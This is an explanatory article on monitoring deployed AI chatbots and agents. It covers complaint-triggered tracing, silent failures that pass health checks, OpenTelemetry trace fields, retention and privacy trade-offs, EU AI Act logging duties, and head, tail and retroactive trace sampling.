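# Telemetry for deployed AI systems: complaint-triggered tracing and the failures it misses

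## What traces, complaints and silent failures are

Complaint-triggered tracing is a way of monitoring a released AI system in which the developer keeps, or opens, the full record of an interaction only because someone complained about it. It is one use of telemetry, the data that a running system records about its own operation. The method suits failures that people notice. Chatbots and AI agents also fail in ways that look like success to the user, and developers learn of those failures from complaints mostly by luck.

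A session is one continuous piece of use, such as a conversation or an agent's work on one task. An agent is a language model with access to tools and some freedom to plan its own steps. A trace is the full record of one session, with every model call, tool call, input, output and setting in order. Each step in a trace is called a span. A complaint is any deliberate report that something went wrong, such as a thumbs-down, a feedback command, a support ticket or a public post.

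### One session as a trace

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent whether she can still return headphones that she bought 45 days ago. The shop accepts returns for 30 days. Until last year it accepted them for 60, and an old copy of the policy still sits in the search index. The trace of her session might look like this:

| Span | Operation | What the span records | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
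| 1 | invoke_agent | The whole task, from question to final reply; spans 2 to 6 sit inside it | Success |
| 2 | chat | The model reads the question and asks for the order | Success |
| 3 | execute_tool | The order system returns "headphones, 45 days ago" | Success |
| 4 | chat | The model asks for the returns policy | Success |
| 5 | retrieval | The search returns last year's policy: 60 days | Success |
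| 6 | chat | The model replies that she has 15 days left | Success |

The operation names come from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry, and the documentation of Honeycomb, a monitoring vendor, lists them. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, each model call creates one span, whose name combines the operation and the model name. The conventions still have "Development" status, so details may change. Honeycomb groups several traces under one conversation identifier, whereas here a single trace covers the whole session.

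Metrics are counts and averages over many sessions, such as requests per minute, the share of errors or the typical response time. The headphone session counts as one success. Logs are time-stamped lines that separate components write as they work. The search component's log might record that it returned one document in 80 milliseconds, but an engineer reading that line would not know how the model interpreted the document or who received the answer. The trace joins the steps, so someone who opens it and knows the current policy can use span 5 to explain the mistake in span 6.

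### Why a wrong answer passes a health check

A health check automatically tests whether a server is running and responding. Web servers attach a status code to each reply. A code of 200 means the server handled the request, while codes in the 400s and 500s signal errors. Every step in the headphone session would return 200 because every component completed its own task.

*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) attributes this to how engineers define success. Standard tools count a request as successful if a reply arrives with code 200 within an acceptable time, whether or not the reply is right. The paper catalogues failures in gateways, the software that routes an application's requests to models from several providers, and divides them into loud and silent. A loud failure produces a signal in standard monitoring, such as an error code, a crash or a timeout. A silent failure returns code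 200 and passes every standard health check, but the content of the reply is wrong.

Pandey and Singh's most instructive silent failure came from their own stress tests. A gateway kept the histories of many conversations in one shared store. Each request read a history, waited for the model and then wrote the history back, and nothing stopped other requests from changing the store during the wait. With five sessions at once, the system worked almost perfectly. With 100, the share of conversations that kept their continuity fell to about 28%. The model was receiving fragments of other conversations, and whole turns vanished. Every request returned a 200 (success) status, so Pandey and Singh noticed the failure only because they were also scoring the content of the replies. Their catalogue has just five entries, two of them silent, so it is good evidence of how such failures arise but not of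 how common they are.

Sometimes a failure does produce an error code, but a language model's output obscures it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant agent that gathers notes and sends its owner a digest. A malformed character in scraped text broke a request, and the server returned error 400. A script then saved the error message where news for the next model should have gone. That model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face hosts AI models). The system delivered it as a routine digest, and no detector fired.

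Wu documented 22 incidents of this general kind over eight weeks. A person reading the output found about 70% of the silent failures, while 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks kept passing through most of them. Part of that contrast is due to selection, because Wu included only incidents that the automated checks had missed for a time. The study also covered only one system, whose sole human operator owned it and had a good idea of what a digest should contain, so an ordinary customer would probably catch fewer failures.

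### Visible and silent failures

A visible failure is one that the user can recognise as a failure, such as code that does not run or an agent that books the wrong date and shows it on the screen. A user who sees a fault may still close the window without reporting it. A silent failure raises no alert, and the user either does not recognise it or has no reason to report it. The headphone answer is a silent failure on the day the customer receives it. ChatGPT also failed silently when it gave a New York attorney six non-existent court cases, which the attorney put in a legal brief in 2023. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) recounts that episode and points out that the citations looked valid.

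Other authors use "silent" more broadly. Suppose the customer takes the headphones back to the shop, learns about the 30-day limit and sends an angry support ticket. Pandey and Singh would still call the failure silent, because the health checks kept passing. Bajaj calls a failure silent if it surfaces only through an audit, a user complaint or a manual review, weeks to months later, so this failure would count if the customer's ticket came late enough. Bajaj's own examples include a change in GPT-4's behaviour in March 2023 that developers reported on forums about a week after it began. By this measure, 19 of 36 publicly verifiable incidents were silent. That figure is not the share of failures that complaints miss, since some of Bajaj's silent failures surface through complaints.

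Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, look instead at the user's side, calling a failure invisible if the user gave no overt sign of a problem. They had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and 79% of the failures it found were invisible. These include cases where the user saw the mistake and left, and cases where the user never had a turn in which to object. Users sent only one message in 63% of the conversations, and in the longer ones only 50% of failures were invisible. The ChatGPT models in the collection are now old. When Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the same opening messages, failures were much rarer, but the large majority were still invisible.

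The narrower sense is more useful for designing a monitoring system because the two groups need different remedies. A better feedback button might get users to report some of the failures they notice, but it won't help when they believe a wrong answer. A user can also notice a failure later, as the customer with the headphones did. Her complaint is then useful only if it arrives within the retention window, the time between recording a trace and deleting it.

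### Why developers do not keep and read everything

Storage is the most obvious obstacle. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe a bank whose agents sign up new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. They argue that if the bank logs every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents, retaining and processing the data becomes impractically expensive. More money would not solve the problem either, because several companies hold the data and do not share it. Their article is an opinion piece and gives no storage costs, so each service has to work out how much data it can afford to keep.

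The same example shows the privacy problem. A trace of a bank's sign-up session holds identity details and a credit history, and a complete archive of such traces is a liability even if nobody misuses it. Srikumar and Nguyen want designers to set limits at the start on what goes into the record, who can read it and how long it is kept.

Reading sessions also takes people's time. At even one minute per session, a service with 1,000,000 sessions a day would need about 16,700 hours of reading daily, or more than 2,000 people on eight-hour shifts. Many sessions need longer than a minute. A reviewer at the bank has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement or a discriminatory one, which takes patience and knowledge of banking. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the important ones.

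Developers can pass some of the reading to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's sessions. This takes computing power, and the judge also makes mistakes. Wu's daily judge found real faults, including a fabrication, but it also wrongly flagged an output as cut short.

In practice, developers either keep a sample of traces or use a trigger, an event that causes them to keep or review a trace. A complaint is an attractive trigger because someone who knew what they wanted has already looked at the result, without any work by the developer.

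### What practitioners told NIST

The broadest account of how developers and their customers monitor AI after release is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4. NIST's announcement of the report, *New Report* (9 March 2026), calls the field "vast and fragmented".

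They held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal experts, 26 experts from outside government and 157 attendees from NIST's AI Consortium. They give the total as over 250, though these figures add up to 216. They also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into themes. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations are anonymous and near-verbatim, from notes. The result is a list of difficulties that doesn't measure how many organisations have each one. The workshops also took place well over a year ago, a long time in this field.

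Attendees said they lacked trusted standards, and "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Some did not know what the plan was once a monitor found an anomaly. Attendees also had poor visibility into models and into other companies' applications. They lacked ground truth, meaning answers known to be correct that they could compare with live outputs. In the headphone case, somebody would have to maintain the current returns policy as a reference. Their logs were scattered across distributed infrastructure, which makes a complete trace hard to assemble. One attendee thought practitioners should think harder about what the telemetry they already collect reveals about usage. Attendees also cited cost, privacy and the limits of human review as barriers.

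The attendees' remark most relevant to complaint-triggered tracing was that they expected people to ignore pop-up surveys, or only unhappy people to answer them. Rao and colleagues add, from the research literature, that people may not report a problem if reporting is burdensome or they do not know they can. Both remarks describe selection bias, the error that arises when observed cases differ systematically from the full set of cases.

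### An example service

An example with made-up numbers shows how large this bias can be. A service handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 15,000 fail visibly and 5,000 fail silently. Each session draws at most one complaint.

| Kind of session | Sessions a day | Share that draw a complaint | Complaints a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | 15,000 | 3% | 450 |
| Silent failure | 5,000 | 0.05% | 2.5 |
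| Good session | 980,000 | 0.05% | 490 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 0.09% | 942.5 |

Users sometimes complain about good sessions because they press the wrong button or dislike a correct answer. The complaint rate is tiny, but it applies to 980,000 sessions. Silent failures have the same complaint rate because they look like good sessions to the user. Even the 2.5 complaints in those sessions may be about something else, such as a slow reply.

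A team that opened the trace behind every complaint would read about 943 traces a day. Of these, 48% would contain a visible failure, and nearly all the rest would be sessions in which nothing went wrong. The traces would include 452.5 of the 20,000 failures, or 2.3%. Recall is the share of all real failures that a monitoring method catches, so this method's recall can be at most 2.3%, and it would be lower if reviewers missed faults in the traces they opened. Complaints also give a badly distorted picture of what goes wrong, because silent failures make up a quarter of all failures on this service but only about one in 180 of the failures in those traces.

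If every visible failure drew a complaint, recall could reach 75%, but almost all of the 5,000 silent failures would still go unseen. To find those, the developer needs triggers that do not depend on the user, or an audit sample, which is a set of sessions drawn for review with known probabilities, whether or not anyone complained.

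## Decide what to record, how long to keep it and who may read it

The team has to choose which fields to record before it knows which failures it will be looking for. Whether a complaint or a random draw prompts an engineer to open a trace, the trace contains only those fields. If the headphone trace had no span 5, an engineer investigating the customer's complaint would see the wrong answer but find no explanation for it.

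### What a trace needs

According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), many agent failures are visible only in the trace. The paper recommends recording the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it actually took, and what the environment returned at each step. An engineer also needs to know which model and configuration produced those steps, and which answer the user was looking at.

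| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Identifiers for the session, the trace and each displayed message | Finding the trace behind the answer that the user saw |
| Model requested and model that replied | Noticing that the provider changed the model |
| Versions of the system prompt and the agent | Comparing sessions before and after an edit |
| Settings, such as temperature and random seed | Attempting a rerun under the same conditions |
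| Experiment flags | Checking whether a fault affects only one arm of a test |
| Hardware type and server pool | Finding faults that affect only some machines |
| Tool inputs and outputs in full | Seeing what the model had in front of it |
| The exact output | Judging the reply that the user received |

A system prompt is the set of instructions a developer gives the model before the user's first message. It is long and rarely changes, so the team can store the text once and record only its version number in each trace.

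A user who presses "regenerate" sees two answers in the same turn. Both have the same conversation identifier, so the thumbs-down button should send the identifier of the message on the screen. OpenTelemetry has fields for the conversation and for each model response, but an application that manages its own chat history may have to add the conversation identifier itself.

Teams could easily leave the server pool out of their records, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows why it is useful. In August 2025 a routing fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The routing was "sticky", so once a user reached the wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too. Another fault affected only servers with one type of chip. Without the server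 details, an engineer would see a good reply and a bad reply to apparently identical requests.

A team that has the prompt may still need a record of the output, because running the prompt again may give a different result. Language models choose words partly at random, and a rerun may also take a different path through the tools. Huo and colleagues point out that reproducing a failure means controlling, replaying or at least logging the random elements, and that current testing frameworks give little help with this. Recording the seed makes the same result more likely but doesn't guarantee it. One of Anthropic's faults was worse than ordinary randomness, because its behaviour changed with unrelated factors, including whether debugging tools were on. In such a case, the stored output may be the only evidence of the failure.

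Tool results need the same treatment because the same call can return something different later. Suppose the shop deletes its old returns policy the day after the headphone session. An engineer who repeats the search will get the 30-day policy, and the agent will answer correctly. Under OpenTelemetry's standard format, the record of a retrieved document should include at least an identifier and a relevance score. An identifier that stays the same when someone edits the document won't show which text the model read, so the shop should record the document's version too.

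Wang (2026) notes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the agent spans do not expose a model's private reasoning, so an engineer may have to infer why the agent did something from what it read and what it did next.

### The state of the OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry's conventions are a sensible starting point, but they are still changing. In June 2026 the project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository, as OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms. Wang, who writes for the vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August.

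Greptime (2026), a database vendor, found changes to the generative AI fields in every release from v1.37 to v1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider. Version 1.40 added the retrieval span, so a trace made under an earlier version would have had no standard place to record the search in the headphone session. A dashboard that queries an old field name will show no data from newer traces, and its owner may think the empty chart means there are no problems.

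A company's traces can also mix old and new field names, because OpenTelemetry recommends that existing software using v1.36 or earlier of its conventions keep the old format unless an operator switches it. A team can avoid most of the trouble by storing the conventions' version with each trace and translating field names when traces arrive.

Some of the fields in the table above have no standard name. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* attribute list includes the name of a prompt, the version of an agent and evaluation scores. The score fields could hold the grade from an LLM judge. The list has no fields for the version of a prompt, experiment flags, hardware or server pool. The team has to add the missing fields itself, and should do so early, because it cannot fill them in for sessions that have already ended.

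### Metadata for every session, content for a few

The fields fall into two groups, metadata and content. Metadata describes a session without reproducing what anyone wrote. It includes identifiers, versions, settings, timings, token counts (a token is a word or part of a word) and error codes. Content is the prompts, replies, tool inputs and tool outputs. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that the standard telemetry includes only metadata by default, because content can be sensitive.

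Metadata alone is enough to answer many operational questions. If an agent takes 45 seconds to answer a simple question, the span timings show whether the model was slow, a tool was slow or the agent kept retrying. Token counts show the cost of each request and which prompts use far more tokens than they should. Grouping errors and response times by model version or server pool can show that a fault began with a particular release.

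A team can also use metadata to find failures that nobody reported, once it knows what to look for. After one complaint about the headphones, the shop can search its metadata for every session that retrieved last year's policy document. This gives it a list of customers who may have received the same wrong answer, without anyone reading their conversations. The search works only if the shop records document identifiers for every session, and OpenTelemetry leaves that field off by default.

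Metadata, like a health check, cannot show that an answer is wrong. For example, Anthropic's chip fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts, which timings would not reveal. A partial remedy is to run lightweight checks on the content before deleting it and keep only the results, such as "the reply contains an unexpected script". These checks catch only faults that someone anticipated.

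#### How much space the content takes

Content can grow faster than the conversation does. In OpenTelemetry's format, the input field of each model call holds the chat history that the application sent. If every call resends the whole history, the first message appears in every later span. With *n* calls that each add *m* tokens, the trace stores

*m* + 2*m* + … + *nm* = *mn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens,

although the conversation contains only *mn*. The trace is therefore (*n* + 1)/2 times as long as it needs to be. For an agent that makes 40 calls, that is a factor of 20.5.

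Suppose the average session on the example service has ten model calls that each add 2,000 tokens, at about four bytes a token, plus 10 kilobytes of metadata.

| What the service keeps for all 1,000,000 daily sessions | Per day | Over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 GB | 1.8 TB |
| Content, with each message stored once | 80 GB | 15 TB |
| Content, with the history repeated in every call | 440 GB | 81 TB |

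These sizes are invented, and images, long documents or a monitoring vendor's fees could raise the cost a great deal, but a service of this size could probably afford to store 15 terabytes of text. For a text chatbot, I expect the sensitivity of the content to be a stronger reason for deleting it than the price of storage. Long agent tasks are different because their traces can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure, according to Huo and colleagues.

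#### Where to put the content

OpenTelemetry offers developers three ways to handle the content of conversations. The default is not to record it. Developers can also record it directly on the spans, which suits test environments. For production systems with a lot of data or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in a separate store and putting a reference to it on each span. Engineers can then use the metadata freely while stricter rules protect the conversations.

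OpenTelemetry recommends that the code that uploads content to the separate store run even when the system discards the span. A team that samples its spans may therefore store many conversations that no trace refers to, so it should give the content its own deletion date. OpenTelemetry has also not yet documented a common format for the references from spans to stored content, so a team that changes vendors may have to convert them.

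One workable arrangement for the example service would look like this:

| Record | How long to keep it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata for every session | Six months | Engineers who run the service |
| Content for every session | Until the retention window closes | Nobody, unless a trigger fires |
| Full traces that a trigger has selected | Until the team has fixed the fault and checked the fix | Named reviewers, with a log of each access |

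The retention window has to be long enough for late complaints to arrive, which may take weeks. Keeping the metadata for six months matches the minimum in the EU rules for high-risk systems described below.

Metadata needs some protection too. Rao and colleagues cite research by Chan and colleagues on identifiers for AI agents, which found that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help an outsider identify its user. A six-month record of when someone used a medical chatbot is private even if it includes none of the conversation.

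### When a complaint is also permission

A developer may store conversations that its engineers are not allowed to read. Anthropic's internal controls limit how and when engineers can see users' conversations, "in particular when those interactions are not reported to us as feedback". A complaint to Anthropic therefore suggests where engineers should look and also makes it easier for them to get access. Anthropic says these controls protect users but made its August 2025 faults harder to investigate.

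Under a strict version of the rule, telemetry is complaint-triggered even if the developer stores everything. On the example service, reviewers would still see only 2.5 of the 5,000 silent failures a day, and more storage or better search would not change that. If the team wants an audit sample, it has to get permission for random reviews when it writes its privacy policy, because the people in that sample will not have clicked anything.

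The large providers' consumer terms show how much a user can share with one click. The practices below are as the companies described them in 2025, and they revise these terms often.

- OpenAI told ChatGPT users that if they rated a reply, it might use the entire conversation to train its models, even if they had opted out of training.
- Anthropic kept feedback about Claude's replies for up to five years, far longer than the 30 days it gave for ordinary chats by users who did not allow training.
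- Google let human reviewers, including outside contractors, read some conversations with its Gemini chatbot whether or not the user had sent feedback. It kept reviewed conversations for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if the user deleted the chat.

Google's practice differs most from complaint-triggered access, because its reviewers could find a failure that the user never noticed. Users may not have expected this kind of review. OpenAI's rule could discourage reports, since someone who has just discussed a medical problem may not report a bad answer if doing so also shares everything that came before it. A feedback form could reduce this problem by letting the user send either one reply or the whole conversation, though one reply will often not be enough to find the cause.

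Sharing is even harder when several companies run parts of one system. Rao and colleagues cite Pratt and Tanjaya's warning that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. Promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. A shop that receives a complaint may therefore be unable to pass the full trace to the company that made the model, and that company may be unable to show the shop its own records.

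#### Customers with zero data retention

Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the model provider does not store their prompts and outputs after returning the reply. Such agreements usually have exceptions for legal duties and misuse. If one of these customers complains about a reply a week later, the provider may still have timings and token counts but not the conversation, so the customer has to supply its own copy.

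That makes the customer responsible for the trace. It can reasonably keep one because its own software sends the prompts and often runs the tools. But it cannot record what only the provider knows, such as the server pool. The customer should at least store the provider's response identifier with each reply, so the two companies can match whatever records they have.

Zero data retention also biases the provider's view of its own failures. Banks and hospitals have more reason to ask for it than people who want a recipe, so the missing conversations probably include a large share of the high-stakes ones. The provider cannot correct for this by reading more of the conversations it keeps.

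### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires logging and monitoring for "high-risk" systems. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. An agent that assesses loan applicants would therefore probably count as high-risk, but a shop's returns assistant normally would not. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market under their name, from deployers, who use it in their work.

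Five articles matter most here. In the wording of 2024, they require the following:

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and support monitoring |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise |
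| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system in use, warn the provider and the authorities about risks and serious incidents, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months unless other law says otherwise |
| 72 | Provider | Actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them |

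A serious incident includes a death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report a death within 10 days and some of the gravest cases, such as disruption of critical infrastructure, within two days. It must also investigate, but until it has informed the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A team should therefore preserve the traces and the configuration before it deploys a fix.

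#### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review. It moved the start of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties start 12 months later than planned, on 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the later deadlines for high-risk systems first among eight changes for companies to prioritise.

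Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter from the other three, so a provider should check their dates in the amended text rather than infer them from the headlines. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the whole Act, with additions to the 2024 wording in green and deletions in red.

A ban that can affect ordinary chatbots and image generators applies much sooner, from 2 December 2026. The Act will then prohibit certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban can also cover systems built for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. The recitals say these safeguards should correct "observed or reported misuse". They list both abuse detection and mechanisms for acting on notices, so a provider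 that waits for victims to complain would be missing abuse detection.

#### Whether complaints alone would be enough

I don't think complaint-triggered tracing alone could satisfy these duties, though this is my reading of the wording and not a ruling by a court or regulator. Articles 12 and 19 concern logs that the system generates automatically, whether or not anyone complains. If the example service were a high-risk system and kept records only for sessions with complaints, it would have no logs for more than 999,000 sessions a day.

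That does not mean it would have to keep every conversation for six months. Article 12 refers to recording relevant events and, for most systems, does not specify keeping the full text of each exchange. Keeping metadata for every session and content for a selected few might be enough if the metadata covers those events. The case for this approach is weaker where the risk lies in the content. For example, a loan agent that gives applicants plausible but wrong reasons for a refusal would leave ordinary metadata. However, data protection law requires companies not to keep personal data for longer than they need it.

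Article 72 is the hardest of the five to meet with complaints. Complaints are a legitimate source of performance data, but a provider that only waits for them is not obviously collecting data "actively and systematically". On the example service, it would see at most 2.3% of the failures. Under Article 73, a complaint can alert a provider to a serious incident and start the reporting deadline running, but an applicant who never learns that an AI system helped to reject her will not complain.

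## Retrieve the trace after a complaint

An engineer who receives a complaint can open the trace of the session involved only if the system recorded it and has not yet deleted it. Large services usually keep only a fraction of their traces. Which traces they keep depends on whether the system selects them at the start of the session, shortly after it ends, or only once something has gone wrong.

### Head sampling

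With head sampling, the system gives each session an identifier at the start and decides at random whether to trace it. It passes the decision along with each request, so that either every component records its spans or none does. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes the most common version, which computes the decision from the identifier. Every component then gets the same result, and the stored traces have no gaps.

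The method uses few resources because the system does no tracing work for the sessions it skips. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie et al., 2022) reports that Jaeger, an open-source tracing tool, records 0.1% of requests by default and that some production systems record as few as 0.001%.

At a 0.1% sampling rate, the example service would store 1,000 traces a day. It also receives about 943 complaints a day, but because traces are sampled at random, regardless of complaints, only about one of those complaints would have a stored trace. The team would get a trace of a visible failure that someone had complained about roughly every two days, and one of a silent failure every 400 days. A single fault would need 693 complaints for the team to have an even chance of having stored at least one of their traces.

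### Tail sampling

With tail sampling, every component records its spans and sends them to a central program called a collector. The collector groups the spans by trace, holds them in memory until the trace should be complete, and then applies rules to decide whether to store or discard the whole trace. The rules might keep every trace that contains an error, every trace slower than five seconds, and 1% of the rest.

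The service must therefore record and transmit every trace, including those it will discard. All the spans of a trace must also reach the same collector, so a large installation needs extra infrastructure to route them. OpenTelemetry warns that tail sampling can require dozens or even hundreds of machines.

For complaints, the bigger problem is the collector's short wait, which is 30 seconds by default in OpenTelemetry, according to Zhang and colleagues. In the headphone session, every span succeeded and none ran slowly, so only the 1% rule could have kept the trace. The collector would almost certainly have discarded it before the customer got to the shop and learned that the answer was wrong.

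### Retroactive sampling and Hindsight

With retroactive sampling, each machine briefly holds its own part of every trace, and the system collects the parts only if a trigger fires. Zhang and colleagues set out the method and built a system called Hindsight to test it. They compare it to a car's dashcam, which saves the recent footage when it detects a jolt. It works as follows:

1. When a request arrives, Hindsight gives it an identifier that travels with it from machine to machine.
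2. Each machine writes its spans into a fixed block of its own memory, 1 GB by default. A helper program indexes them by trace but does not send them anywhere.
3. As the request moves on, it leaves "breadcrumbs", which are the addresses of other machines that handled it.
4. If the application detects a symptom, such as an error or an unusually slow reply, it fires a trigger that carries the trace's identifier.
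5. A coordinator follows the breadcrumbs from the machine where the trigger fired until it has contacted every machine that handled the request.
6. Each of those machines sets its part of the trace aside and sends it to the central store.
7. A trace without a trigger expires. Once a machine's memory is 80% full, the helper program deletes whichever trace has gone longest without activity.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a cluster running 93 small services, modelled on traffic from Alibaba. They marked a random 1% of requests as worth keeping and compared how many of those requests' traces each method captured.

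| Method | Loss of peak throughput | Marked traces captured whole | Highest network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1% | Almost none | About 1% | 1.4 MB/s |
| Tail sampling | 14% | About 100% at 1,000 requests a second, 28% at 3,000 | 78 MB/s |
| Hindsight | Under 3.5% | 99–100% at every load | 2.6 MB/s |

Tail sampling did badly because the network and the collector could not keep up. The services' sending queues filled and dropped spans at random, so at peak load it captured fewer complete traces than head sampling. More collectors would have improved its score but added expense. Hindsight's low overhead is the more general result, since writing to local memory takes nanoseconds and only the selected traces cross the network. But the test made detection easy, because the application fired the trigger as soon as a marked request finished.

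### Why people are too slow for Hindsight

Zhang and colleagues designed Hindsight for symptoms that software can detect during or just after a request. They expect most machines to learn of a trigger within seconds or milliseconds, and consider a retention window of tens of seconds long enough.

They also measured the effect of late triggers. With 10 MB of memory per machine, a delay of half a second cut the share of complete traces from nearly 100% to 58%. With 100 MB, more than 90% survived a delay of three seconds, but fewer than 20% survived 6.4 seconds. They estimate that the default 1 GB gives a window of about a minute. In a much busier test, the window was only 5.2 seconds.

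A user needs longer than that to read a reply, decide that it is wrong and find the feedback button. If the reply is code, the fault may show up the next day.

A chatbot fills memory more slowly than the services in those tests. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports tens to a few hundred spans for a typical run of an AI agent, and 64 for one representative run. At about 3 kB a span, 64 spans take up roughly 200 kB, which is between the earlier estimates for the example service of 90 kB a session (with each message stored once) and 450 kB (with the history repeated in every call). At 200 kB a session, the service produces 200 GB of traces a day, or 2.3 MB a second. Ten minutes of traces take up 1.4 GB, which fits easily in a server's memory, but thirty days take up 6 TB and belong on disk.

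### Later systems

VictoriaMetrics (2026), a monitoring vendor, built a prototype that moves Hindsight's idea to disk. Each machine queues its full spans on local disk and sends a central server only a 33-byte summary of each span, containing the trace's identifier, the start and end times and a status code. The server picks which traces to keep and notifies the machines. In the vendor's own benchmark, this used about 70% less network traffic than tail sampling and 60–70% less processor time and memory.

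This design would suit complaints in one respect, because tracing a complaint requires only the identifier from the summary. However, the prototype forwards a selected trace only when its spans reach the end of the queue. This delay doesn't matter with a one-minute queue, but with a thirty-day queue an engineer could wait weeks for the trace. Handling complaints requires a store where engineers can look up a trace by its identifier immediately.

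Ordinary tail sampling can also hold waiting traces on disk, so operators can lengthen the wait without running out of memory. Elastic, another vendor, contributed a disk-based version to OpenTelemetry and says it uses roughly twice the processor time.

*Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) proposes keeping selected spans instead of whole traces. This saves space but seems risky for complaints about AI systems, because the important span may look unremarkable, like the successful search in the headphone trace.

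Services built on language models can often take the simpler option of collecting everything and deleting it later. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* advises developers not to sample language model and agent calls at all. OpenTelemetry suggests considering sampling once a service reaches about 1,000 traces a second, and the example service averages 12. It could send all its traces to a central store and delete each one after thirty days unless a complaint arrives. This is in effect tail sampling with a thirty-day wait instead of a thirty-second one. Retroactive sampling still makes sense for much busier services and for content that should stay where it is. For example, a coding agent on a customer's laptop could keep its traces there and upload one only when the customer sends feedback.

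LangSmith, LangChain's tracing product for AI agents, works much like this. It stores traces centrally for a short base period (14 days in March 2026), which some actions extend. LangChain's *Why are my traces being automatically upgraded to extended retention?* said in December 2025 that any feedback would extend a trace's retention to 400 days. According to LangChain's *Usage and billing*, feedback sent by an application now extends retention only if the call explicitly asks for it, and feedback entered in LangSmith's own interface never does. For new traces from 14 September 2026, the longest retention period for cloud customers is 180 days. A team that set up its feedback button under the old rules should check that it still extends retention, because complaints may be arriving while the traces behind them expire after the base period.

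### How long the retention window has to be

Let *D* be the delay between the end of a session and the complaint, and *W* the retention window, counted from the same moment. The trace is still there when the complaint arrives if *D* ≤ *W*, so

share of complaints with a surviving trace = P(*D* ≤ *W*),

which is the share of complaints that arrive within the window. If the team takes a further time *L* to act on a complaint, the share falls to P(*D* ≤ *W* − *L*). A support desk that reads its tickets after two days has in effect shortened its window by two days.

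The shares in the second column below are assumptions for illustration, not measurements.

| Retention window | Complaints that arrive within it (assumed) | Complaints a day with a surviving trace | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20% | 189 | 0.14 GB |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 471 | 1.4 GB |
| 1 day | 75% | 707 | 200 GB |
| 7 days | 88% | 829 | 1.4 TB |
| 30 days | 97% | 914 | 6 TB |

On these assumptions, extending the window from ten minutes to thirty days nearly doubles the number of complaints an engineer can investigate. It probably also changes which faults the team sees, because someone who complains within ten minutes has usually seen the problem on the screen, while later complaints are more likely to concern answers that looked right at first. With a short window, engineers would therefore be unable to investigate many of the few complaints that silent failures produce.

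A team should replace the assumed shares with its own delays, calculated from the times of the session and the complaint. It has to include complaints whose traces are no longer stored. If it counts only complaints matched to a stored trace, no delay can exceed the retention window, so any window will look long enough. The metadata that the example service keeps for six months avoids most of this problem.

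Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation needs more time. They also suggest starting with a longer period where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases. Complaints about purchases may also come late, since a customer may not notice a wrong charge until the card statement arrives.

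### What to do when a complaint arrives

#### Find the trace

A feedback button can identify the trace automatically if the application returns the trace's identifier with each reply, as in the example in Databricks' *Collect user feedback*. LangChain generates a separate feedback address for each run of an agent. It also lets an application attach feedback to a single step, which helps if a user objects to one search result in a long piece of research.

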